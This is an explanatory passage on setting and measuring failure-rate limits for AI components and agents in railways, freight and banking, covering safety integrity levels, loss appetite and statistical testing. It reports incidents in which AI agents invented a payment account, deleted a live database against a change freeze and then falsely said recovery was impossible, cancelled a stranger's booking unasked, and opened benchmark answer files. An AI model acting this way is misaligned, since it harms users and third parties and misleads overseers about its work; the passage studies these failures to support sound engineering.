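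Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) leaves out harm that arises between components. Suppose a bank's fraud classifier holds a payment for review, and the bank's software reports it as "not completed". The customer's payment agent is instructed to resend any payment that is not completed within an hour, so it sends a second one, which the classifier also holds. A clerk confirms that the supplier is genuine and releases both payments. The supplier is paid twice even though every part followed its specification. Separate FMEAs of the classifier and the agent could easily miss this. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) suits such cases better, because the analyst starts from a loss and works down through the instructions and feedback that pass between the parts.

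An FMEA also tends to treat failures one at a time, so it can miss a common cause that disables both a component and its backup. It lists only the failures that somebody thought of. For outputs that nobody anticipated, Smith and colleagues expect designers to rely more on detection and recovery while the system is running.

### Three recorded cases

The recorded case closest to the misrouted payment occurred in Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, controlling its stock, prices and messages to customers. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time the model told them to send money to an account it had invented. It also invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist.

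Anthropic attributes many of the model's mistakes to inadequate prompts and business tools, but does not separately explain the false account. It also does not say how much money was lost this way or whether anyone paid into it. The shop lost money overall, and the steepest fall came from metal cubes that the model sold for less than they had cost.

The second case involved invented records as well as a destructive action. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database even though he had declared a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

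That false message could have done more damage than the deletion, because if Lemkin had believed it, a reversible error would have become permanent. The agent also generated an explanation that it had "panicked", but investigators should not treat this as a record of the cause, because it was only more generated text.

Replit's design contributed to the failure. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this should never have been possible. The company announced automatic separation of development and production databases, and said it was working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Lemkin complained that he had no way to enforce the freeze, so it amounted to a request. The published accounts don't include the financial cost of the incident.

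Secondary records of this case are unreliable. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, describes permanent data loss and invented data that covered up the error. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the data was recovered, and lists a database of 4,000 fictional people as a separate mistake.

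In the third case, an agent took an action that nobody requested. Andrew Bird, from Melbourne, used OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks online, to book gym classes. He was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. Information Age reports that the agent cancelled the place of the person in first position, which moved Bird to third. He asked it to reverse the cancellation, but it could not. Bird learned of the error almost at once, but the other customer still lost their place in the queue.

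The booking software had a conventional flaw, which was that it did not check whether a cancellation came from the member who held the place. The agent's error was to test that flaw on a stranger's booking. In *AI Genie in the Wild*, the security researcher Schneier (2026) writes that he had used this sort of example as a hypothetical in talks.

The evidence is weaker than the publicity suggests. The story depends on the account of Bird, who works for a company that sells AI products. Press.lv, a Latvian news site relaying a BBC report, reports that he declined an interview and deleted his blog post about the incident without explaining why. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* notes that no police force or regulator has publicly called it an attack.

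### Whose error was it?

Headlines about such cases tend to blame the AI, but the causes are usually mixed.

| Case | Model error | Human decision or conventional flaw | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Invented a payment account | Prompts and tools that Anthropic considers inadequate | No figure for the false account |
| Replit | Deleted live data, gave false advice about recovery and invented records | A development agent could reach production data | Data unavailable until Lemkin restored it |
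| Gym booking | Cancelled a stranger's place | The software accepted cancellations from the wrong person | One place on a waiting list |

An investigator can separate the causes by asking whether the model's output was wrong given the information it received, and whether the surrounding system should have rejected that output. If a clerk types a supplier's old account number into the company's records and the payment component copies it accurately, the error is the clerk's. The investigator can then tell a model error from a conventional bug by reading the component's unprocessed output, as with the double-booked platform.

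None of the three cases comes from a railway, a freight company or a bank, and there is little public evidence from those industries. SC Media published a commentary that applies the gym case to finance, where a broker's screen might show order limits that its servers do not enforce. The argument is plausible, but it is based on the gym case and laboratory tests, and includes no example of a loss at a bank.

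The lack of well-documented cases is weak evidence that these industries avoid such errors. All three incidents became public because the people involved chose to describe them, and a clerk who corrects a false shipment the same afternoon has little reason to publicize it. An operator will probably learn more from its own refunds, complaints and manual corrections, if it saves the original request and the model's output with each one.

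## Setting a limit on how often the component may fail

An operator can set a limit on how often a failure may happen before anyone has measured how often it does, because the limit depends on the harm the failure causes. The operator decides how much harm it can tolerate in a year, works out how many failures would cause that much, and divides that number among the parts that could cause them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each double-booked platform in live dispatching causes 15 minutes of delay across all trains, and that the railway accepts 300 minutes a month from this cause. That allows 20 double bookings a month. If the component makes 30,000 platform assignments a month, the limit is one double booking in 1,500 assignments. The planning office could accept a much higher rate from the same component, because double bookings are easy to fix there.

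When a failure can kill, engineers start from an acceptable risk of death. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, uses the example of an articulated lorry on a motorway when another vehicle cuts in front of it. He takes one death in 100 million hours as the acceptable risk. He then lists what needs its own requirement to keep the lorry within that limit, including the following distance, the accuracy of perception, the brakes, the steering and the controller's response time. A fleet of 10,000 lorries, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would cover 100 million hours in a little over three years, so even this strict limit would allow about one death in that time.

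### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, sets a numerical target for each safety integrity level (SIL). Some secondary sources misprint the targets, so the table below uses the first edition's wording as given in IEC (1997), a late draft from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The notation 10⁻³ means one in a thousand.

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
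|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The low-demand column is for functions that a plant needs once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly column is for functions in frequent or constant use. At one demand a year, the two columns give nearly the same limit, because 10⁻⁵ failures a year divided by 8,760 hours is about 10⁻⁹ an hour.

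Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ* lists the low-demand figures under the heading "per hour". Anyone who relied on it could accept a SIL 4 function that fails once in 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months of continuous operation. The standard requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years.

Most of the components that railways, freight companies and banks use receive hundreds or thousands of demands a day, so the low-demand column would be misleading for them too. A component that failed on one demand in 100,000 would be at the strictest end of SIL 4 in that column. If it received 200,000 demands a day, it would fail twice a day.

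The standard also forbids anyone to claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per demand or 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for a single safety-related system, because the committee considered these the best rates achievable with relatively complex technology. The current edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), keeps the same limits. A lower figure is allowed for two or more systems together if they are independent enough.

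These numbers are targets, and for software nobody checks them by counting failures. The IEC accepts that engineers can calculate a failure rate only for random hardware failures, and asks them to judge systematic ones qualitatively. Under the 2010 edition, a developer who meets all the standard's requirements for a level may claim that level's numerical target for the function. A SIL 3 label on a program therefore describes how carefully people developed it. The label would mean the same for a learned component, if a developer could earn it, because all of that component's faults are systematic. The National Academies conclude that today's learned components do not meet safety-critical standards, because their statistical basis gives too little weight to rare events and nobody can guarantee that they will perform equally well in all conditions.

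IEC's draft of the standard's third edition (2025) keeps both tables of targets and clarifies how artificial intelligence fits into the standard's scope, mostly by referring to guidance elsewhere. The 61508 Association expects the edition to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

### Tolerable hazard rates on the railway

European rail engineers start from a hazard, such as a signal that clears while another train occupies the route. They set a tolerable hazard rate (THR) for it, the highest frequency per hour they will accept, and divide that rate among the functions that could cause the hazard. Each function's share determines its SIL, using the same hourly bands as the table above.

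Suppose a hazard has a THR of 10⁻⁸ per hour and any of four functions could cause it. Dividing the THR equally gives each function a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which falls in SIL 4. This division is safe even if the four functions tend to fail together, because the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. If the hazard instead requires two failures at once, the engineer can multiply their probabilities only if the failures are independent.

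An EU regulation of 2015 sets harmonised failure-rate targets for technical systems on the railway. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with many victims and multiple deaths, developers need not reduce the risk further once they have shown a rate of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour or less. For accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour. If a network had 1,000 systems in constant use, each with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, one such failure would occur about every 114 years on average.

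These figures don't normally apply to a learned component that proposes platforms or train sequences, because the interlocking protects against collisions when the component makes a mistake. Its error limit depends on how much delay the railway will tolerate. A learned obstacle detector would need a limit on its hazard rate if a train relied on it to stop.

### From a flight hour to a single image

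Pai works through the whole derivation for an aircraft warning system, and believes his paper is the first to systematically link system safety to the performance of a learned model. The warning system is part of an emergency braking design for aircraft on the ground. A camera films the taxiway, a neural network looks for "No Entry" signs in each image, and ordinary code counts the detections. If there are enough, the system warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area.

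The derivation starts with how severe a failure would be. Pilots also look out for the signs, so the warning adds extra protection. The safety assessment therefore rates a failure of the warning as "minor", meaning that it slightly reduces safety margins, causes passengers some physical discomfort or gives the crew slightly more work. American aviation guidance allows minor failures at a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

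Only part of this allowance can go to the neural network, because broken hardware or a fault in the braking controller can also make the warning fail. An earlier safety assessment of the same system used a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole, and allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. That is about a tenth of the limit for the whole warning function, which is about 4 × 10⁻³ over the assumed four-hour flight.

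An aircraft passes two of these signs on an average flight, so the component has two chances to fail. Halving the allowed chance of failure gives 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000. Pai calls this a limit per flight, but it is in effect the largest acceptable chance of missing any one sign.

The last step is from signs to images. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available for a warning, and the code confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. The component therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If p is the chance that it fails on one image, and the images are independent, then:

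P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.124, the sum is almost exactly the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the network may fail on at most 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. At that rate the sum is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

On paper, a network that misses one image in ten is good enough here because the system looks 12 times and a pilot is also watching, although the miss rate alone would make it look unfit for any safety purpose. The limit also depends on how many detections the code needs to confirm a sign. The network could miss about 17% of images if the code needed only five detections, but only about 8% if it needed seven. Requiring fewer detections would probably cause more false alarms. Pai leaves false alarms for future work and acknowledges that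 omitting them makes his requirements more optimistic than they should be.

The method's weak point is still its assumption that images fail independently. If sun glare made the network miss one sign in ten in all 12 images of that sign, and it missed no others, the network would still meet the 10% requirement for each image. But the component would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. A buyer who uses this method should ask for the failure rate per sign, measured on complete approaches, as well as the rate per image.

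### How banks set limits

Banks have no table that links severity to a failure rate. Instead, the board sets a loss appetite, which is the amount it is prepared to lose in a year, and managers divide it among causes such as fraud, staff mistakes and system errors. The bank converts a share into a failure rate by dividing that share by the average loss per failure and then by the number of payments a year.

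A limit on the average loss does not rule out a disastrous one. Twelve losses of £20,000 use up the same allowance as one loss of £240,000, but losing a single payment of £50 million could threaten a small bank. A bank therefore also needs a limit on any single loss, and lower permitted failure rates for large payments. The National Academies recommend much lower error rates where the harm is more severe. They warn that ordinary training works against this, because it minimises the average error and can make rare cases worse to improve common ones. For a payment component, the rare cases may well include the largest transfers.

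Loss appetite also differs from a safety limit because the bank sets its own. A £20,000 loss is trivial to a large bank but may leave a supplier who is waiting for the money unable to pay wages. Who ultimately bears the loss depends partly on the law.

Banks also limit how long a service may stop. The maximum tolerable disruption is the longest a service can stop before the harm to customers and the financial system becomes intolerable. British supervisors call it an impact tolerance. A bank might decide that payments may stop for no more than four hours. If 200,000 payment instructions arrive evenly over a day, a four-hour stop delays about 33,000 of them.

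A bank could reduce its misrouted payments to zero by making no payments, so it needs limits on both misrouted payments and disruption. Every safeguard that holds payments or shuts down the component may use up some of the tolerable disruption. The British flight plan system likewise protected controllers from false data by disconnecting itself, which caused mass disruption.

### Errors over many steps

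An agent needs a stricter limit per step than a component that produces a single output. Suppose an agent books a shipment in 20 steps, from opening the customer's email to sending the confirmation, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and all must succeed, the chance of a correct booking is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
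|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% |

To get 99% of the 20-step bookings right, the company needs a failure rate of about one in 2,000 per step. For small rates, dividing the tolerable failure rate for the task by the number of steps gives approximately the rate needed per step.

Real steps are seldom independent. If one email in a hundred is so confusing that the agent fails at every step, and it never fails on the others, then each step succeeds 99% of the time and 99% of bookings succeed. If instead each failure falls on a different booking, only 80% succeed. A success rate of 99% per step is therefore consistent with anything from 80% to 99% for the whole task, and the company has to measure complete bookings to find its agent's actual rate. The calculation also assumes that a failed step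 ruins the booking. If the agent notices and corrects half of its failures, independently at each step, the success rate rises from 82% to about 90%.

A failure rate for a single output is hard to interpret, as Pai's 12 images and the agent's 20 steps show. The braking system can miss six of the images and still confirm the sign, so a network with 90% accuracy is enough. The agent has one attempt at each step and must get all 20 right, so 99% accuracy per step may be too low. Failures at different steps also have different consequences. An agent that searches for the wrong customer can search again, but it may be unable to recall a mistaken payment.

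### A limit for a payment component

A hypothetical bank uses a learned component to prepare 200,000 payment instructions a day, every day of the year. The component gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, which makes 200 errors a day and 73,000 a year. For simplicity, we assume that every error would send money to the wrong account if nothing stopped it.

The board accepts losses of £240,000 a year from this cause. A misrouted payment that the bank fails to recover costs it £20,000 on average, so the limit is 12 unrecovered misrouted payments a year. Dividing by the number of instructions gives the limit for each one:

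12 ÷ (200,000 × 365) = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷

That is about one in six million, which is far too low to demonstrate with a few thousand test payments. The component makes 73,000 errors a year and the bank can tolerate 12, so the bank's safeguards have to cut the number about 6,000-fold. They can either stop a payment before settlement or recover the money afterwards, since the limit applies only to payments that the bank fails to recover.

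The limit of 12 failures a year can look extremely strict or lax, depending on the unit. Per instruction, it is about 60 times stricter than the lowest failure probability that IEC 61508 lets anyone claim for a single system in low-demand mode. Per hour, it is 1.4 × 10⁻³, which is more than 100 times too frequent even for SIL 1. Neither figure gives the bank a SIL, because these levels apply to safety functions, but the comparison shows why a rate needs its unit.

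The board also has to decide whether 12 is an average or a ceiling. If losses occur independently and average 12 a year, the bank will have more than 12 in about 42% of years. To stay at or below 12 in 19 years out of 20, it would need an average of about 7.7, and its safeguards would have to cut errors about 9,500-fold. The calculations here treat 12 as an average, as Pai's aviation limits do. Clustered errors make bad years more likely. If a supplier changes its invoice layout and the component then misreads 15 invoices in one morning, those errors alone could put the bank over its annual limit.

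The bank can close the gap by improving the component, the safeguards or both. A tenfold improvement in the component, to one error in 10,000, would still leave 20 errors a day, but the safeguards would then need to cut errors only about 600-fold. The National Academies describe choosing an accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting more training data, the resulting error rate, and the cost and complexity of dealing with errors elsewhere in the system.

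Three independent safeguards in a row can achieve a roughly 6,000-fold reduction in errors, even if each lets through about one error in 18. However, IEC lets engineers assume independence only for systems that work in different ways, use different technology, are physically separate, and share neither critical parts nor maintenance procedures. For other systems, a separate analysis must show that they are independent enough.

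Payment safeguards can easily fail this test, because several of them may check the same invoice and the same supplier record. Suppose that 1% of the component's errors are payments to a supplier's old account, and that none of the three safeguards can detect them because the name is familiar, the account number is valid and the amount is normal. Two such payments a day would get through, or 730 a year. That is about 60 times the bank's limit, even if the safeguards caught all of the year's other 72,270 errors.

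## Measuring how often the component fails

The bank in the last example can tolerate 12 unrecovered misrouted payments a year, or about one in six million. To find out whether it meets that limit, the bank has to watch the system handle payments, count the failures and work out what it can conclude from the count.

### Finding faults and estimating a rate

Debug testing looks for failures so that engineers can fix them, and it favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in service and estimates how often it will fail there. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, where an instructor makes the learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to a driving examination, where the examiner wants to see something close to an ordinary drive.

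Suppose a tester collects 500 awkward invoices, with handwriting, two account numbers or unusual date formats, and the payment component gets 100 of them wrong. These errors give the developers plenty to work on, but the 20% failure rate doesn't predict how often the component will fail in normal use. To estimate that, a colleague draws 10,000 of last month's payments at random and finds 10 errors. This sample may reveal no new kind of error, but it shows that the component gets about 1 payment in 1,000 wrong.

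Most public benchmarks are closer to debug testing, because their designers choose difficult tasks to expose weaknesses. A language model that scores 80% on such a benchmark could fail on far more or far fewer than one in five shipment emails.

One set of tests can serve both purposes if the tester corrects for the uneven sampling. In the earlier example of a bank's payment mix, 0.2% of payments went abroad and the component failed on 1 in 20 of those. A random sample of 10,000 payments would contain about 20 foreign ones, with perhaps one failure among them. The tester can instead check 2,000 foreign payments, find about 100 failures, and multiply the resulting 5% failure rate by the 0.2% share to find that foreign payments add 0.0001 to the overall rate. If the bank later wins an exporter as a customer, it can recalculate the overall rate with the new payment shares without repeating the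 tests, provided that the new foreign payments resemble the old ones.

The tester also has to decide what counts as one demand and what counts as a failure. For an agent that resolves billing disputes, a demand could be a single message or a whole dispute. The tester might or might not count a dispute as a failure if the agent hands it over to a person or the customer stops replying. Two testers who decide differently can report very different rates from the same records.

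### The rule of three

The probability of failure on demand is the combined frequency of all the inputs that the component gets wrong. There are too many possible inputs to add up these frequencies directly, so testers estimate the probability by drawing n demands at random from real use and dividing the number of failures, k, by n.

If there are no failures, the estimate is zero, which is too good to believe. A more useful figure is the highest failure rate that could plausibly have gone unnoticed. If the true rate is p and the demands are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

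(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 error-free payments, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, meaning that a system with a higher rate would have passed this test less than one time in 20.

For the bank's limit of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, the rule requires about 18 million error-free instructions, or 91 days of traffic at 200,000 a day. The test has to cover the whole system, including the safeguards and the recovery of money, because the component alone makes 200 errors a day. The bank then has to wait a few more weeks before declaring success, because a supplier may take three weeks to report a missing payment.

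A system that only just meets the limit would average three failures in 91 days, so it has only a 5% chance of completing this test without one. Even a system with a failure rate ten times lower would fail the test about one time in four. The test can allow for failures if it runs longer. Allowing one raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the length of the test to 144 days, and allowing two raises them to 6.3 and 192 days. The bank should fix the length of the test and the number of failures allowed in advance, because it can't claim 95% confidence if it keeps testing until the figures look good.

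Planting errors is a faster way to test the safeguards. The safeguards must let through no more than about 1 error in 6,000, so by the same rule they would have to stop about 18,000 planted errors without missing one. A test copy of the system could process that many in hours. It is harder to make the planted errors resemble the component's own. If the testers plant random account numbers, a check of the digits will catch nearly all of them, but the test won't show how often the safeguards stop payments to a supplier's old account.

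### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

The table applies the rule of three to the limits from the previous section. The bank can finish its test in three months only because it handles so many payments.

| Function | Limit | Failure-free experience needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live platform assignment, 30,000 a month | 1 double booking in 1,500 | 4,500 assignments | 4 to 5 days |
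| Payment system, 200,000 instructions a day | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per instruction | 18 million instructions | 91 days |
| 10,000 automated lorries, 3,000 hours a year each | 1 death in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 10 years |
| 1,000 railway systems in constant use | 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours | 342 years |

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined two possible ways around the problem. Engineers can plot how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs and extend the curve into the future, but Butler and Finelli found that this still takes too much testing. Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and multiply the versions' failure probabilities. This works only if the versions fail independently,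 which no practical experiment could confirm at such low failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a failure-free record says about the future. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only about 50%. For separate demands, the chance that the next m all succeed after n successes is:

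(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 91 error-free days, the bank therefore has about a one in two chance of another 91. An assessor with good reasons to trust the system could start from a more favourable opinion of it. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether evidence such as careful development could supply those reasons, and concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to support a claim that complex software fails only once in a billion hours.

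Simulation can produce hours of experience much faster than real operation. But a simulator contains only the situations its builders included, so engineers would have to show that it represents real use accurately enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. This is a reason to keep learned components out of roles that need such low failure rates, as DB InfraGO does by leaving collision protection to the interlocking.

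### What spoils an estimate

The arithmetic assumes that testers sample from real use, judge every output correctly, collect independent results and test the same component that will go into service. In practice, any of these assumptions can fail.

The easiest mistake is using the wrong operational profile. If the bank tests on last year's payments and the exporter has arrived since then, the measured failure rate will be less than a quarter of the real one. Sampling only completed payments causes a less obvious bias, because it leaves out the strange invoices that made the system stop.

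A faulty oracle distorts the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and a clerk checks the results. The clerk misses one failure in ten, which barely matters, but also marks 1 correct payment in 1,000 as wrong. The measured rate is then about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all the recorded failures are the clerk's errors. Checking every recorded failure a second time would remove most of these errors, but the failures the clerk missed are much harder to find.

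Published tests also contain errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a test of how agents handle customer service requests. It dropped 24 of them because other researchers had found errors such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Scores rose considerably without the faulty tasks.

Princeton's researchers also tested agents on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and found faults in the test that had helped the agents. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that the correct answers were in a folder the agents could open, and that some agents went straight to websites that published them. Another fault made the agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Princeton corrected these problems before publishing the final results, but a company that builds its own test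 may not check it as closely.

When test results depend on one another, the sample is effectively smaller than it looks. If 3,000 error-free test payments came from 30 suppliers, with 100 invoices each, and the component always gets a supplier's layout either entirely right or entirely wrong, the bank has effectively tested only 30 layouts. The rule of three then puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 10% instead of 0.1%. Similarly, running the same email 100 times shows how consistently the component handles that email but gives almost no evidence about other emails.

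When the model version changes, the count starts again. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, 133 days later. A bank that began testing GPT-5.2 on its release day, tested for 91 days and then waited three weeks for complaints would have had about three weeks to use the result before the newer model appeared. It could keep the old model for as long as the provider offered it, and it could also run the new one in shadow mode, where the component processes real payments but nobody acts on its output. Zhao notes that traditional software engineering has methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next. These methods need an argument that the versions behave alike, which is hard to make for a retrained model.

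### Separate rates for separate situations

Measuring the failure rate separately for each group can reveal a group that the component serves badly, such as the wheelchair users in the earlier example, but rare groups have very few results to measure. Two recent methods deal with this shortage.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that shares evidence between related groups of tasks. It sorts a language model's tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++ within coding. It treats the domains as independent because failures in coding reveal little about performance in law. Within a domain, a subdomain with few results takes its estimate partly from the others. The method then multiplies each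 subdomain's success rate by its share of real use and adds up the results, first for each domain and then for the whole model.

A freight company might treat booking emails as one domain and the customers' languages as subdomains. If it has tested 900 English emails and only 10 Polish ones, the English results would strongly influence the estimated failure rate for Polish. This is sensible if the model is about equally accurate in both languages, but if it is much less accurate in Polish, the estimate will be too low until the company has tested more Polish emails.

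HIP-LLM also shows how much an estimate depends on the assessor's prior beliefs. The assessor gives a range of starting opinions instead of one. In a simplified version, one end of the range might be equivalent to having already seen one wrong answer and three right ones, and the other end to having seen three wrong and one right. If the model then gets 3 emails wrong out of 10, the estimated failure rate lies between 4/14 and 6/14, or 29% and 43%. If it gets 300 wrong out of 1,000, the starting opinion hardly matters, because the range shrinks to between 30.0% and 30.2%.

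The result can be a failure rate or the chance that the next n tasks will all succeed, which is often more useful to an operator. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the method on several benchmark datasets. These tests can show that the calculation works, but a company would still have to supply the shares from its own traffic. The method also assumes that every task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones. That suits a component that reads one email at a time, but the paper excludes agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools.

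Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a component's working conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and count successes and failures separately in each. When the situation is uncertain, they split the result between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% chance that it was raining when a failure occurred, they count 0.8 of a failure in the rainy situation and 0.2 in the dry one.

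They first tried the method on a simulated detector with known failure rates in eight situations. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates were close to the true rates, though the rarer situations still had wider margins of uncertainty. They then applied it to YOLOv12, a neural network that finds objects in images, using road scenes from the public dataset BDD100K. The figures below show recall, the share of people in the images that the network found.

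| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The estimate for fog adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which turns 5 out of 22 into 6 out of 24. This correction barely changes the estimates for large groups, but it prevents extreme estimates for tiny ones. For example, the dataset contained one truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. A plain count would put recall at zero, while CUBICS gives 33% and marks the estimate as mostly uncertain.

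If the network's recall in fog were 65% and each result were independent, it would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 tries. This is strong evidence that the network is worse in fog, unless the 22 people appeared in only a few images. In that case their results would not be independent, and the evidence would be much weaker.

CUBICS also depends on putting each case in the right group. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some clear daytime results under fog, the recall for fog appeared to improve, and even a small share of misfiled results had a visible effect. A bank would have the same problem if its records marked domestic payments in dollars as foreign.

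### How consistently agents behave

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured how agents behave but did not try to estimate a probability of failure on demand. They argue that the classical definition of reliability does not yet fit agents. An agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule, so it isn't clear what counts as a failure. It may also meet websites, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance. Zhao disagrees, arguing that the definition still holds and only the modelling becomes harder. The Princeton group's objection is strong for a general assistant that people can ask for anything, but weaker for an agent that only books freight, because the company can define a correct booking and count how often each kind of request arrives.

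The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and on the 26 remaining τ-bench airline tasks. In the airline tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. Each agent was to attempt every task five times under the same conditions, with the temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were.

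They score outcome consistency for each task with the formula:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs on a task in which the agent succeeded. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four out of five give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three out of five give 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, since it behaves the same way every time. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

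An earlier version of the study used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so a task with four successes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. That version's consistency figures are therefore too low.

With the corrected formula, outcome consistency is still low to moderate, and smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The order can matter a great deal for a payment agent, which might send the money before it checks the account. Agents were less consistent on GAIA than on the airline tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA for overall consistency, which covers actions and costs as well as outcomes, against 0.84 on the airline tasks, according to Princeton's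 *Agent* page for the model.

The next table gives results for single models. It draws on Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and, for two newer models, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
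| Tasks with mixed results | 7 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| Success rate kept after rewording | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Runs that broke a rule | 50 of 78 | 4 of 78 | 5 of 78 |

The counts in the table follow from the published scores, which fit three runs per task better than the planned five. For example, a success rate of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) gives that figure. The other scores for these three models also fit 78 runs.

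GPT-5.5 succeeded far more often than GPT-5.2, but the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from six to five, which could easily be chance. Claude 3 Haiku was almost as consistent as GPT-5.2, mainly because it failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks every time. A consistency score is therefore of little use without the success rate.

Three or five runs are too few to prove that a task is stable, because they could miss a failure, just as a few replays could miss the platform conflict. The simulated customer is also a language model, so its replies may cause some of the variation in the airline tasks.

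To test the effect of rewording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, typos and missing words, though the meaning was supposed to stay the same. GPT-5.2's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 60.3% to about 53%, while GPT-5.5's did not fall. Several models did markedly worse on the GAIA tasks after rewording. The researchers' explanation is that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may start a different web search. If so, an agent should be less sensitive to wording when it fills in a booking form with fixed fields than when it searches freely through old emails.

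Technical faults had surprisingly little effect on most models, but this test may have been too easy. The researchers set 20% of calls to tools and other software to fail. In their published pseudocode, however, the test program retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would then end in a fault that reached the agent.

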